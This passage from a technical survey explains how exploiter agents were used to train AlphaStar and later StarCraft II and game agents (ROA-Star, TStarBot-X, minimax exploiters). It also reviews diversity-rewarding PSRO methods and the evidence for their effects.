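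The easier curriculum addresses this by having an exploiter with less than a 20% chance of beating the current main agents play half its games against frozen copies of them, chosen with f_var. Suppose a new exploiter wins 2% of its games against the latest copy, 10% against an older one and 50% against one from early in training. With f_var, these copies would get about 5%, 25% and 70% of the curriculum games. With f_hard and p = 2, they would get about 48%, 40% and 12%, and the exploiter would lose most of these games. As the exploiter improves, f_var shifts these games toward more recent copies. Once it wins at least 20% of its games against the current main agents, it plays only them.

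Published versions of this rule differ. According to the forum post, the code outline released with AlphaStar uses a threshold of 10% instead of 20%. DI-engine's exploiters play frozen copies in all of their games while they are below the threshold, instead of in half. An exploiter that trained only against old copies could become good at an attack that no longer works, because later versions of the agent may have fixed the weakness. Playing some games against the current agent helps avoid this.

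Saving a copy of the exploiter once it wins 70% of its games lets the main agents train against the exploit while they are still vulnerable to it. Under the squared weighting, an exploiter with that win rate against a main agent counts as much as 196 players that the main agent beats 95% of the time. Waiting until the exploiter won nearly every game would provide a slightly stronger opponent, but the main agents would start learning to counter the exploit later.

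An exploiter joins the league early only if it wins more than 70% of its games against all three main agents. One whose attack always beats the Zerg agent but fails against the Terran and Protoss agents joins only when it reaches 4 billion steps. This limit also prevents an exploiter from spending weeks on an approach that isn't working. It lets some exploiters that never succeeded into the league, but they take up little training time because PFSP rarely selects a player that the main agent beats easily.

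After a main exploiter saves a frozen copy of itself, it always resets. If it continued from its current network, it would probably refine its existing attack, or adjust it slightly each time the main agent found a defence. Resetting gives it a chance to find other attacks, while the frozen copy preserves the old one. But the exploiter also loses general skills, such as controlling an army well, and has to relearn them on every attempt.

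Resetting exploiters is practical only with enough computing power and a good starting agent. *TStarBot-X* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) describes an attempt at Tencent to rebuild the league for Zerg alone, with learners that together processed data at about one thirtieth of AlphaStar's rate. Keeping AlphaStar's number of steps between resets would have meant waiting more than ten days for each new exploiter. With fewer steps, the exploiters could hardly catch up with the main agent, and the gap widened as training went on. Tencent's starting agent, trained to imitate humans, was also weaker than AlphaStar's, so each reset set an exploiter back further.

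### League exploiters

A league exploiter looks for what Vinyals and colleagues call global blind spots, which are strategies that no player in the league, main agent or exploiter, has learned to beat. It trains against all the frozen players, including former exploiters, using prioritized fictitious self-play (PFSP). Main exploiters cannot find these blind spots because they play only against the main agents and their past versions.

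No main exploiter targets the league exploiters, so they can rely on strategies with obvious weaknesses, which makes unusual plans easier to develop. A league exploiter still meets frozen players that defeat a risky attack, but it can keep using a plan that beats most of them. At the time limit, that plan enters the league even if it never reached a win rate above 70% against every player.

League exploiters may reset at only a quarter of their saves because beating everyone in a league of hundreds of players takes broader skill than beating three, although Vinyals and colleagues do not explain the exact figure. On average, a league exploiter goes through four saves between resets, or 8 billion steps if it always runs to the time limit. The chance of passing eight saves in a row without a reset is 0.75⁸, or about 10%, so some train for much longer. The league therefore gets some new strategies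 with little practice and some older ones that have had several days to improve.

### How many attempts an exploiter gets

A main exploiter that always ran to the limit of 4 billion steps would get about 47 fresh attempts in 44 days, because 4 billion steps take about 22 hours at 50,000 steps per second. Any early success would leave time for more attempts. This is an estimate based on figures from Vinyals and colleagues, who do not report the number of resets.

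The real speed seems to have been slightly lower. Player 40 of a main agent appeared on day 20, which is one copy every 12 hours instead of every 11. At that speed, an attempt takes 24 hours, which matches Han and colleagues' figure. The minimum then falls to 44 attempts per main exploiter, so the three would have made at least 130 or so in total. League exploiters would have reset about every two days, or roughly 22 times each.

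Most exploiters probably entered the league because they ran out of time, not because they reached their 70% targets. If every exploiter had run to its time limit and each main agent had saved a copy every 12 hours, the 44 days would have produced 264 copies of main agents, 132 main exploiters and 528 league exploiters. That total of 924 is slightly above the reported "almost 900", and early successes would have raised it further. The inputs to this estimate are rounded, and slightly slower training would leave room for a few dozen early successes, but not for hundreds.

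Each attempt is a substantial search. A ten-minute game has about 1,600 steps at 370 milliseconds each, and each recorded step is used twice, so 4 billion steps correspond to roughly a million games.

The 45 attempts are not independent, because each begins with the same network for its race and uses the same learning algorithm, although the main agents change between attempts. If that starting point makes an attack practically impossible to find, more attempts will not help, as with the oracle that cannot find Scissors.

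### What human play helps exploiters find

To create the starting point, Vinyals and colleagues trained a network for each race to predict the actions in 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%. They then trained it further on 16,000 winning games by very highly rated players. Without any reinforcement learning, the resulting networks ranked above 84% of human players. They could build every unit in the game, and their strategy varied from one game to the next.

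An exploiter that starts here already knows plans that random exploration would almost never produce. David Choi of DeepMind, one of AlphaStar's lead developers, gives the example of the Banshee in a 2020 master's thesis. This Terran aircraft can become invisible and do great damage to an opponent with poor defences. To use it, a player has to scout the opponent, put up a series of buildings, produce the aircraft, research invisibility, and then attack and retreat at the right moments. A player who skips any of these steps is worse off than one who never tried the plan.

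A made-up example illustrates how much learning from human games can help. If a beginner had a 1% chance of getting each of the five parts right, it would complete the full plan once in 10 billion games, but one attempt lasts only about a million. An agent that had learned the parts from human games and got each one right half the time would complete the plan in about 3% of its games. Reinforcement learning could then improve the timing and, if the plan beat the main agent, lead the exploiter to use it more often.

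Human play continues to influence the agents after training begins. The training algorithm penalizes every agent, including exploiters, when its action probabilities differ from those of the human-imitating agent. This prevents an agent from quickly abandoning plans that do not work at first. Main agents also receive extra rewards for following build orders and unit choices sampled from human games. According to Han and colleagues, exploiters do not use these samples, so an exploiter can settle on whichever opening works best.

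### What human play may hide

The same penalty makes some attacks harder to find. An exploit that depends on moves people almost never make starts with a very low probability, and the exploiter has to win with it often enough to outweigh the penalty. Each reset also returns the exploiter to playing like a human. If every main exploiter fails against a main agent, that is fairly good evidence that attacks close to ordinary human play are hard to find, but much weaker evidence that stranger attacks are.

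Human games also reflect what works against humans. A plan that good opponents defeat easily will be rare in the recordings, especially among the winning games used in the final stage of imitation, but the main agent might still lose to it. An exploiter could discover such a plan by combining familiar actions in a new way, though starting from human play helps less with finding it.

Tencent's experiments suggest that the starting point affects what exploiters find. In repeated runs with AlphaStar's original design, the main agent settled on one of two early attacks within a few days, and the whole league used a narrow range of units. Han and colleagues then trained the human-imitating agent further on six separate sets of games, each featuring a particular unit or strategy, and started some exploiters from the resulting agents. The exploiters in this league used a much wider range of units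 and buildings. They also changed the reset rules, so the new starting points may not explain the entire difference. All six starting points still came from human play.

Basing the exploiters on human play was probably a sensible trade-off for AlphaStar. Vinyals and colleagues used human data partly to make the agents robust against strategies that people were likely to use, and the final test was against human opponents on the official game server. DeepMind also considered it almost impossible to find successful strategies in StarCraft without prior knowledge, even with a league of exploiters. An exploiter without human habits might have tried stranger strategies, but with these methods it would probably have spent its million games learning the basics of the game.

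## What AlphaStar's exploiters contributed

The most direct evidence that exploiters helped AlphaStar comes from an ablation, an experiment that compares a system with and without a given component. Vinyals and colleagues trained one league with only main agents, one that also had main exploiters, and one with both kinds of exploiter. All the agents played Protoss on a single map, Kairos Junction, and training stopped after 10 billion steps.

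| League | Elo rating of main agents | Relative population performance of the league |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| With main and league exploiters | 1,824 | 62% |

Adding both kinds of exploiter raised the main agents' rating by 284 points, compared with only 21 from adding past versions to pure self-play. A 284-point lead would mean winning 84% of games on the chess scale, but the paper uses a different conversion. Its formula gives a win rate of about 67%, and its approximation to that formula gives about 76%.

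Human data made a larger difference than exploiters did. In the same simplified setting, and without exploiters, an agent that did not learn from human games reached a rating of 149, well below the "very easy" opponent built into StarCraft II (418). Starting from the human-imitating agent brought the rating to 1,020. The penalty for departing from human play raised it to 1,400, and the rewards for following human build orders raised it to 1,540.

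The ablation covers only the early part of training. At the full league's speed, 10 billion steps take 2.3 days, about a twentieth of the 44-day run. If the 10-billion-step limit applied to each learner separately, a main exploiter that ran out of time on every attempt would have finished two attempts and half of a third. The gain might have been larger with more attempts, or smaller once the main agents were far ahead of the network each exploiter starts from.

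### The choice of test opponents

The ratings come from games against a fixed set of test opponents, which included 17 agents that each followed a particular strategy, as well as 20 early main agents and 20 early league exploiters from the full league. An agent that trained with league exploiters had therefore practised against opponents made by the same method, and from the same kind of starting network, as more than a third of the test set. Some of the last 131 points may reflect familiarity with this type of opponent rather than a general ability to cope with unusual attacks.

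This objection applies less to the 153 points from main exploiters, since the set of test opponents contained no main exploiters. But DeepMind's own training methods produced all of those opponents, so even this gain might not carry over to opponents from elsewhere.

### Comparing whole leagues

Relative population performance, which Balduzzi and colleagues introduced, compares two populations instead of two agents. Suppose that the owner of league A and the owner of league B each choose one agent to play a game, without knowing the other's choice. Each owner picks a probability mixture over the league's agents, and the two mixtures form a Nash equilibrium. The measure is A's chance of winning:

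RPP(A, B) = Σ_i Σ_j p_i W_ij q_j,

where W_ij is the share of games that A's agent i wins against B's agent j, and p and q are the equilibrium mixtures. A made-up example has two agents on each side, and the entries are A's win rates:

| | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 90% | 20% |
| A2 | 30% | 60% |

A wins 50% on average over the four pairings. But B can choose B2 more often, and in equilibrium A plays A1 30% of the time and wins 48% of games. Adding a copy of A1 to the league doesn't change this. If A instead adds an agent that wins 40% of its games against B1 and 90% against B2, its relative population performance rises to 61%. Adding agents therefore improves a league's score only if they make the league harder to counter.

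The rise from 6% to 62% is good evidence that the leagues with exploiters were much stronger as groups. It is weaker evidence about the main agents, because the exploiters also count as available players. In principle, a league could score well because one of its exploiters can counter an attack that still beats the main agent, and only the main agent plays people. The measure also doesn't cover strategies that neither population contains. Vinyals and colleagues call it a measure of exploitability, but they do not name the opposing population in their figure, so the percentages are more useful for ranking the three leagues than as absolute values.

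### How varied the attacks were

Vinyals and colleagues recorded how many of each unit the Protoss agents built throughout the 44-day run. The exploiters switched rapidly between combinations of units, while the main agents did not. Resetting the exploiters therefore seems to have made them try different armies, as intended.

A new army does not necessarily expose a new weakness. It may lose every game, or two very different armies may win for the same reason, such as the main agent's failure to scout. Balduzzi and colleagues propose a measure, effective diversity, that excludes such cases by counting only differences that change results, so "agents that lose in new and surprising ways" add nothing to it. It is calculated from how strongly the agents in the population's equilibrium beat one another. *Modelling Behavioural Diversity for Learning in Open-Ended Games* (2021) points out that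 effective diversity is zero if one agent dominates the rest. This holds however many kinds of army the others build.

The league's table of results is better evidence because it records who beat whom. Vinyals and colleagues counted rock-paper-scissors cycles, groups of three players in which each beats the next in at least 70% of games. They found about 3,000,000 cycles with at least one exploiter and about 200 among main agents alone. Part of this gap exists because the league had many more exploiters than main agents. If about 264 of the 900 players were copies of main agents, as the saving rules suggest, about 3 million groups of three contain only main agents and 118 million contain an exploiter. Cycles then occur in about one in 40 of the groups with an exploiter and about one in 15,000 of the groups without one. So exploiters brought in strategies different enough to create cycles,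 which rarely formed among main agents alone.

But the 3,000,000 cycles could come from only a few weaknesses. Three groups of 144 near-identical players, with the first beating the second, the second beating the third and the third beating the first, would produce about that many. Near-copies are likely because a league exploiter resets after only a quarter of its saves and otherwise continues training the same network.

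Other analyses of the league's results also find that strength explains most of them. *Equilibrium-Invariant Embedding, Metric Space, and Fundamental Set of 2×2 Normal-Form Games* (2023) finds that most interactions in the table of 888 players are cases of dominance, with a significant cyclic part. In *Navigating the Landscape of Multiplayer Games*, Omidshafiei, Tuyls and colleagues (2020) compared games by the network of which strategies beat which, and found that the AlphaStar league was close to artificial games with a clear order of strength and far from rock-paper-scissors.

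Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) observe in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* that the cycles began to appear as exploiters joined the league. They also warn against treating the table as a representation of StarCraft II itself. For example, the first players in the league look almost as if they were trying to lose, because every later player trained to beat them and they never trained to defend themselves.

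### Strategies held out of training

The 17 strategy-following agents in the test set also served as a separate check on the full league. Vinyals and colleagues trained them without exploiters and had each follow a hand-picked plan. The plans included building flying units early and the cannon rush, in which a Protoss player builds defensive cannons close to the opponent's base in the opening minutes. The league's main agents never trained against these 17 agents, but they beat a steadily growing share of them over the 44 days.

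The axis of the published figure shows the percentage of strategies beaten, but the caption describes the share of held-out agents that beat the main agents. According to the paper's text, the main agents did better against these opponents over time, which matches the axis label.

A strategy counts as beaten if the main agent wins more than 80 of 160 games against it. A strategy that still wins 79 games (49%) therefore counts as beaten, although a person who could win that often against a Grandmaster-level agent would have found something useful. The figure gives only the total, so it does not show which strategies remained difficult.

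The test suggests that the main agents became more robust to plans they had not practised against. It is unclear how much of this came from exploiters, because there is no matching curve for a full-length league without them. A main agent might learn to stop an early air attack by playing against an exploiter that uses one, or through more general practice at scouting and fighting. The test also used only seventeen plans, all of which experts already considered interesting, so it is limited evidence of whether exploiters found weaknesses nobody had thought of.

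### Signs of steady progress

Vinyals and colleagues checked whether the league was cycling through the same strategies by calculating the Nash equilibrium of all its players at successive points in training. Cycling would have made old players useful again from time to time, but most of the weight in the equilibrium fell on recent players. Player 40, for example, was part of the equilibrium from its creation on day 20 until newer agents completely dominated it five days later. This is good evidence that the main agents did not forget much of what they had learned.

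The figure shows little about how many weaknesses the exploiters found. It numbers only the main agents, so it doesn't show how much weight exploiters received. The mixture could also be concentrated on a few recent agents whether those agents had learned to stop two kinds of attack or 200.

The main exploiters' ratings fell during training, even though the rules for training them stayed the same. Vinyals and colleagues take this, together with the results against held-out strategies, as a sign that the main agents had become more robust. That may well be right, but the exploiters may also have had too little training to catch up with a stronger target, a problem Han and colleagues found in Tencent's league.

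The rating is also an indirect measure of an exploiter's success, because it comes from games against the entire league, while a main exploiter has to beat only the main agents. A main exploiter with a narrow attack that always beats the main agents but fails against most other players would have a low rating even though it did what it was trained to do. Win rates against the current main agents at the end of each attempt would be a more direct measure.

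### Results against human players

DeepMind tested the finished agents on Battle.net, the official online service for StarCraft II, where the software matches players of similar rating. Each of the three main agents played 30 final games:

| AlphaStar's race | Rating | Games won |
|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 6,275 | 25 of 30 |
| Terran | 6,048 | 18 of 30 |
| Zerg | 5,835 | 18 of 30 |

All three ratings were at Grandmaster level, the highest on the service. Vinyals and colleagues place AlphaStar above 99.8% of the roughly 90,000 ranked players on the European server. Before league training, the human-imitating agents had an average rating of 3,699, so the league as a whole improved them greatly. DeepMind's only other test on Battle.net used the same agents after 27 days of training, so the games against people cannot show how much of the improvement came from exploiters.

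The matches were also a poor test for repeatable weaknesses. AlphaStar played under anonymous account names, and DeepMind spread the final games over several accounts to make the agents harder to identify. An opponent who won with an odd attack usually could not tell that they had beaten AlphaStar, or arrange a rematch to try the attack again. The paper acknowledges that these conditions do not directly measure AlphaStar's "susceptibility to exploitation under repeated play".

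Thirty games are also too few to detect a rare attack reliably. Suppose 3% of opponents use a strategy that beats the agent every time. The chance that none of 30 opponents uses it is 0.97³⁰, or about 40%. Even if one does, it adds only one loss to several others.

### Losses to uncommon strategies

DeepMind released recordings of all the Battle.net games, so other researchers could look for such losses. In *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* (2023), Huang, Wu and colleagues report that Grandmaster players easily defeated AlphaStar with uncommon strategies such as the cannon rush. They attribute this to poor scouting. In the recordings, AlphaStar rarely sends units to find out what the opponent is doing, so it may not notice an unusual plan in time to respond.

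Huang and colleagues were presenting a rival system and promoting its better scouting, but anyone can check the recordings. It is less clear how often the finished agent lost to cannon rushes, because the recordings also include the two earlier versions of AlphaStar. The finished Protoss agent lost only three of its 14 games against other Protoss players, so cannon rushes beat it at most three times in that match-up. Even so, a loss to a simple, well-known plan is informative about a league that had trained for 44 days with nine exploiters running throughout.

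The cannon rush was one of the 17 held-out strategies, so DeepMind can't have overlooked it. The main agents may never have learned to beat the test agent that used it, or they may have beaten that agent and still lost to people who carried out the plan differently. Telling which happened would require separate results for each strategy. Either way, the rising share of strategies beaten did not mean that the agents were safe against the best human versions of them.

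Experts who saw the system in 2019 had similar doubts. Garisto (2019) reports that Dave Churchill, an AI researcher who reviewed the AlphaStar paper for *Nature*, considered it the strongest AI system for any StarCraft game but still vulnerable to strategies it had not seen. The professional player Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz praised the new version in DeepMind's October 2019 announcement, but said, "I can still spot some of the system's weaknesses".

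### MaNa's win over an earlier version

MaNa beat AlphaStar in an exhibition match that DeepMind reported in January 2019, but that was the preliminary version, which trained in a different league and played only Protoss against Protoss on one map. In December 2018, the preliminary version had beaten MaNa and another professional, Dario "TLO" Wünsch, 5–0 each.

In those ten games, AlphaStar could see the details of all visible units without moving a camera. For the exhibition, DeepMind used a prototype that had to control the camera as a human player does and had trained for only seven days. MaNa's win therefore exposed a weakness in that prototype and is not evidence about the exploiters that trained the Grandmaster-level agents. The earlier 5–0 results are not evidence of resistance to repeated attack either, because DeepMind drew a different agent from the league's equilibrium mixture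 for each game of a match. A weakness that a player found in one game might not have existed in his next opponent.

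## Keeping exploiters strong and varied

If exploiters win less often as training goes on, the win rate alone doesn't show whether the main agent has become harder to beat or the exploiters are searching less well. Vinyals and colleagues took the falling ratings of AlphaStar's main exploiters as a sign that the main agents had become more robust. Huang and colleagues at Tencent rebuilt AlphaStar's league before designing their own system, ROA-Star, and came to suspect instead that the exploiters were searching less well.

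### Two explanations for a falling win rate

The rebuilt league trained for ten days, with all agents playing Protoss on one map. In matches between its agents, the exploiters gradually lost their ability to counter the main agent. Huang and colleagues suggest that an exploiter that starts from human play and explores freely is less and less likely to find a plan that works against a strong opponent.

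To find out whether exploiters are losing because the main agent has become more robust or because they are missing its weaknesses, a developer can freeze a late version of the main agent and train new exploiters against it with several times the usual budget or a different starting point. If the new exploiters win, the regular ones missed a weakness. If they also lose, the main agent has probably become more robust, although a better search might still succeed. The developer should also run the harder search on an agent with a known weakness, such as a copy of the main agent that cannot build anything that detects invisible units. If the search misses that weakness, it has probably missed others in the main agent.

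Huang and colleagues did not run this test, but one of their comparisons comes close. They had the day-ten main agents from the rebuilt league and ROA-Star each play 100 games against every player from both leagues. The rebuilt league's main agent won 70.2% of its games on average but only 1% against its toughest opponent. For ROA-Star's main agent, the figures were 84.1% and 44%. At least one opponent could therefore beat the rebuilt league's main agent easily while that league's own exploiters were struggling, so greater robustness cannot fully explain why they struggled, at least in this league. Huang and colleagues do not identify the toughest opponent. It may have been ROA-Star's main agent, which was stronger in general, rather than an exploiter with a special attack.

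The result may not hold for DeepMind's league. ROA-Star's main exploiters trained for at most 400 million steps per attempt, a tenth of AlphaStar's limit. The rebuilt league ran on the same computing resources as ROA-Star, so its exploiters may have fallen behind sooner than DeepMind's did.

### ROA-Star's exploiters

ROA-Star narrows the search by giving most exploiters a plan to follow. The plans come from 120,938 recorded games between human Protoss players. Huang and colleagues grouped these games by build order, the sequence in which a player makes buildings and units, and sampled evenly from the groups to get 193 plans. Each plan lists the first 20 buildings and units, plus some totals for the whole game.

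The main agent practises these plans during training, as AlphaStar's main agents did. For each plan, the league keeps a running average of the main agent's win rate and another of how far the main agent departs from the listed build order. A low win rate may only mean that the main agent cannot carry out the plan, so the league needs both averages. It uses them to assign plans to two new types of exploiter:

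| | Exploitative exploiter | Explorative exploiter | AlphaStar's original type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of resets | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| Starting point | Latest main agent | Human-imitating agent | Human-imitating agent |
| Plan | One of the 10% with which the main agent wins most | One of the 15% that the main agent follows least accurately | None |
| Intended target | Weaknesses in controlling units | Weaknesses in strategy | Any |

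An exploitative exploiter starts about as strong as the main agent it targets, so it doesn't need days to relearn how to control an army. It keeps the same plan until its next reset, which lets it refine one strategy. But it also inherits the main agent's habits, such as never building aircraft.

The explorative exploiter is meant to try what the main agent neglects. The usual reward for following a plan compares the plan's whole list of items with what the agent built. This did not work well, because an agent could earn much of the reward by making the common units on the list and skipping the crucial ones. Huang and colleagues therefore reward an explorative exploiter for each correct item only up to its first mistake. An extra training term then raises the probability of the item it should have built at that point, so the exploiter learns the plan from the beginning, one item at a time.

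The new training was tested on six plans, each a list of things to build, that the main agent followed badly. After 400 million steps with the old reward, exploiters never completed any of the six lists. With the new training, exploiters that had built everything else on a list correctly also got the last item right 50% to 80% of the time.

The new exploiters still did not often win outright. ROA-Star's main exploiter saved 113 copies in 50 days. It would have saved about 110 if every attempt had run to the time limit, so few attempts can have reached the target of a 70% win rate much before the limit. However, Huang and colleagues report that the main agent always had evenly matched opponents, which is enough to keep it learning.

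### How much the exploiters contributed

ROA-Star also added opponent modelling. A separate network, trained on human games, estimates what the opponent has built out of sight, and every agent in the league receives its estimate. The agents also earn a reward when scouting makes the estimate more accurate. Huang and colleagues trained versions with and without each change for five days, then had their main agents play one another. The table gives each main agent's win rate against its worst opponent:

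| Training method | Worst win rate |
|---|---|
| Rebuilt AlphaStar | 6% |
| With exploiters that follow random plans | 12% |
| With opponent modelling only | 19% |
| With the two new exploiters only | 21% |
| ROA-Star (both changes) | 50% |

Changing the exploiters alone added 15 percentage points, and opponent modelling alone added 13. Together they added 44, so each seems to make the other more effective. However, the hardest opponent for the other four agents was probably ROA-Star's main agent, the strongest of the group, which had no equally strong rival to face. The test also included only main agents, so it measured general strength more than resistance to an attack designed for one target.

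The new exploiters did better than exploiters with random plans, but they also had different starting points and rewards, so the choice of plans may explain only part of the difference. In another test, explorative exploiters without exploitative ones produced a stronger main agent than exploiters with random plans did, and adding exploitative exploiters improved it further.

Huang and colleagues trained four opponents to follow fixed strategies, without exploiters. Opponent modelling raised the main agent's win rate from 22% to 52% against the opponent that relied on Stalkers, a common ground unit, and by 6 to 10 points against the other three. Some losses that seem to come from gaps in the set of training opponents may therefore happen because the agent fails to notice what its opponent is doing, and adding more exploiters might not fix those efficiently.

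The finished ROA-Star agent then played 20 games against each of three professionals, ranked 19th, 25th and 39th among Protoss players. Huang and colleagues encouraged the players to look for weaknesses, let them study recordings between games, and paid two of them more for a win than for a loss. A player who found a weakness could exploit it again in later games, which AlphaStar's opponents could not do. ROA-Star won 12–8 against one player and tied 10–10 with the other two, for 32 wins in 60 games.

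ROA-Star was ahead of all three players early on, but its win rate fell as they learned about it. Two of the matches ended in ties, so it must have lost more than half of the later games in those. No player found an attack that beat it every time, though 20 games is a short time to look for one. These games tested the whole system after 50 days of training, so they don't show how much the exploiters contributed.

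### When a small league loses its variety

Tencent's earlier system, TStarBot-X, had trouble keeping its exploiters varied as well as strong. Han and colleagues first copied AlphaStar's league using only Zerg agents, with one main agent, two main exploiters and two league exploiters. Within five days, the agents were building little besides the same five units. An earlier run of more than 20 days ended with much the same units, so more time alone did not bring the variety back.

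A narrow range of units is not necessarily a failure. In recordings of AlphaStar's games against people, Han and colleagues found that its Zerg agent used only four kinds of unit whenever it played another Zerg. The recordings are consistent with two explanations: good play in this match-up could need little variety, or even AlphaStar's much larger league could have explored too little.

To restore variety, Han and colleagues added specific exploiters, each of which starts from one of their six specialized human-imitating agents and returns to it at each reset. They also introduced two types of exploiter that can continue from earlier ones:

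- An evolutionary exploiter continues from whichever of its predecessors has the best win rate against the main agent. It tends to refine one line of attack.
- An adaptive evolutionary exploiter continues from a predecessor that wins between 20% and 50% of its games against the main agent, choosing the one closest to 50%. It considers only predecessors that no later exploiter has continued from. If none qualifies, it starts from the human-imitating agent.

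Suppose one adaptive exploiter now wins 48% of its games against the main agent and another wins 40%. The next exploiter continues from the one that wins 48%. Once the main agent has learned to hold both below 20%, the next exploiter starts afresh. Under this rule, an attack is developed further while it is promising and dropped when the main agent can counter it well.

Continuing from a strong predecessor can also cause problems if exploiters save copies too often. Han and colleagues found that evolutionary exploiters then added several strong players with nearly the same strategy to the league, and the main agent's estimates of its chances of winning shifted sharply. They therefore made each training attempt last at least 300 million steps.

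The main agent also overreacted to individual exploiters. For a while, one strong exploiter walled off its base and then attacked quickly with aircraft. The main agent learned to build anti-aircraft defences whenever it saw a wall, even without any sign of aircraft. This worked well against that exploiter but wasted resources against opponents who built walls for other reasons.

The new exploiters brought the variety back, and the league's main agent won nine of ten games against two players at Master level, one level below Grandmaster. Han and colleagues did not test the new exploiters one type at a time, and they also gave the main agent some hand-written rules, such as building anti-aircraft units after seeing enemy aircraft, which probably helped it respond to different opponents.

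### Using what the main agent knows

Another way to strengthen exploiters is to give them more information about their target. Bairamian, Marcotte and colleagues (2024), in *Minimax Exploiter*, use the fact that a developer has full access to the main agent, including its estimate of how well it is doing. An ordinary exploiter learns only at the end of a game whether it has won. A minimax exploiter also receives a signal after every move, based on how good the main agent thinks its own position is:

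reward = game reward − αγ max_a Q(s′, a).

Here s′ is the position after the exploiter's move, and Q(s′, a) is the main agent's estimate of its score if it then chooses action a. The discount factor γ, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less, and α sets the strength of the signal. The exploiter therefore earns more for moves that leave the main agent with poor prospects. At the end of the game, only the game reward counts. The researchers also shift the extra term so that it never rises above zero, because an exploiter might otherwise prolong a game to collect more of it.

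The signal's usefulness depends on how accurate the main agent's estimates are. In noughts and crosses, where the opponent's evaluation was perfect, an exploiter that learned from that evaluation alone did as well as one that also used the game reward. In Connect 4, where the opponent looked only three moves ahead, an exploiter that learned from the evaluation alone failed completely, but adding a weak signal (α = 0.01) to the game reward still made learning much faster than using the game reward alone. In an Atari boxing game, the minimax exploiter learned faster than one rewarded only for winning, but more slowly than one rewarded for every punch it landed.

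The largest test was in *For Honor*, a commercial sword-fighting game made by Ubisoft, where several of the researchers worked. The league had one main agent and one main exploiter. The exploiter succeeded when it beat a frozen main agent in 85% of duels. In each of three 24-hour runs, minimax exploiters succeeded 11 times. Exploiters rewarded for hitting the opponent, or penalized for being hit, succeeded at most nine times, and ordinary exploiters fewer. Over 100 hours, minimax exploiters succeeded 16 times and ordinary ones 13.

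The main agent that trained with minimax exploiters won 66% to 80% of its 1,000 duels against each of the other three main agents. But having more exploiters succeed did not always produce a better main agent. In their best run, the exploiters with a penalty for being hit succeeded more often than the ordinary ones, yet their main agent lost 67% of its duels against the main agent from the ordinary league. Perhaps the successes were too similar for it to learn much from them.

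Minimax exploiters may also miss the most surprising weaknesses, because the signal steers them towards positions that the main agent already considers bad. A blind spot is often a position that the main agent considers good but then loses from, and the signal steers the exploiter away from such positions. A small α reduces this problem, because a win still earns the full game reward. Bairamian and colleagues did not test whether minimax exploiters find different kinds of attack from those that ordinary exploiters find.

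### Rewarding exploiters for being different

Researchers working on PSRO have tried to reward variety directly. Instead of asking the oracle only for a policy that scores well against the current meta-strategy, they ask it to maximize

score against the meta-strategy + λ × difference from the existing population,

where λ sets how much the difference counts. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Unifying Behavioral and Response Diversity for Open-ended Learning in Zero-sum Games*, distinguish two meanings of difference. Behavioural diversity compares what policies do, that is, which situations they reach and which actions they take there. Response diversity compares their results against the same opponents. Two policies can take different routes through a maze and get the same score, while a single changed step can turn success into failure.

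Liu and colleagues tested response diversity and behavioural diversity in a small game with built-in cycles, in which players choose points on a map of several hills. Exploitability was 0.132 with no diversity term, 0.138 with response diversity, 0.133 with both kinds and 0.411 with behavioural diversity alone. They argue that exploitability is an unfair measure here because it measures only the mixture the solver chose. When they estimated the performance of each population's best possible mixture, behavioural diversity alone was only slightly worse than the rest, and the combination was slightly better. Behavioural diversity alone therefore probably produced adequate policies that the solver mixed badly.

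Response diversity has a different problem, because results can also be new in useless ways. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Space Diversity for Non-Transitive Games*, point out that an agent can get unusual results by losing on purpose. They also prove that a population with a wider range of results can be more exploitable than one with a narrower range. Their example extends rock-paper-scissors by giving one player improved versions of the three moves, each of which also beats the ordinary version of itself. This player's population already contains scissors, super-rock and super-paper. The opponent's population contains only rock and paper, so nobody has yet played against scissors:

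| This player's strategy | Against rock | Against paper | Against scissors (not yet in the population) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scissors | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Super-rock | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Super-paper | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Candidate A: super-scissors | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Candidate B: rock or super-rock, half the time each | 0.5 | −1 | 1 |

Against rock and paper, candidate A gets the same results as scissors, so it adds no response diversity. No mixture of the existing strategies reproduces candidate B's results, so a method that rewards response diversity would prefer B. But super-rock does at least as well as B against every move, so adding B leaves the most this player can guarantee at 0.2 points per game. The value of the game is 1/3, so the player's exploitability stays at 1/3 − 1/5, or about 0.13. Adding A lets the player choose evenly among the three super moves and guarantee 1/3, which reduces exploitability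 to zero. The diversity measure fails here because A's advantage appears only against an opponent missing from the table.

Yao and colleagues instead measure how far a new policy's choices are from those of every mixture of the existing policies, which they call policy space diversity. This measure does not depend on which opponents are in the table, so it would count super-scissors as new. They prove that widening the range of available mixtures in this way never makes the least exploitable mixture more exploitable, though it may not make it less so. Candidate B also widens the range, because it sometimes plays ordinary rock, but it brings no benefit, so the search for a high score is still needed to pick out the useful differences.

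The weight λ therefore has to be chosen carefully, and Yao and colleagues offer no rule for choosing it in advance. In Leduc poker, they found an exploitability of 0.590 without the diversity term, 0.356 at a weight of 0.5 and 0.664 at a weight of 5. In a version of the hills game, the best weight was 2, and even a weight of 50 was much better than leaving the term out. Behavioural measures like this one add little computation. Calculating the diversity took 7.9% of the computing time in Leduc poker, and *Simulation-Free PSRO* (2026) notes that behavioural terms need no additional games between members of the population.

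A newer comparison by Zhang and colleagues is less favourable. They ran PSRO with and without policy space diversity on 13-card Goofspiel, using the same number of training steps and four ways of setting the meta-strategy. (One of them, AlphaRank, weights policies according to how well they would survive in an evolving population.) Lower scores mean a less exploitable population:

| Meta-strategy | 19.2 million steps, without diversity | 19.2 million steps, with diversity | 153.6 million steps, without diversity | 153.6 million steps, with diversity |
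|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 0.579 | 0.670 | 0.193 | 0.211 |
| Equal probabilities | 0.500 | 0.554 | 0.230 | 0.149 |
| Projected replicator dynamics | 0.667 | 0.739 | 0.366 | 0.309 |
| AlphaRank | 0.459 | 0.599 | 0.178 | 0.160 |

Early in training, the diversity term made all four versions worse. By the end it had helped three of them, though the differences for AlphaRank and the Nash equilibrium are within the variation between runs. A likely reason is that each new policy gives up some strength to be different, which helps only once the population is large enough to use the variety. Global PSRO still did better (0.046). Adding a diversity term when it generated its candidates helped clearly in Leduc poker and less consistently in other games.

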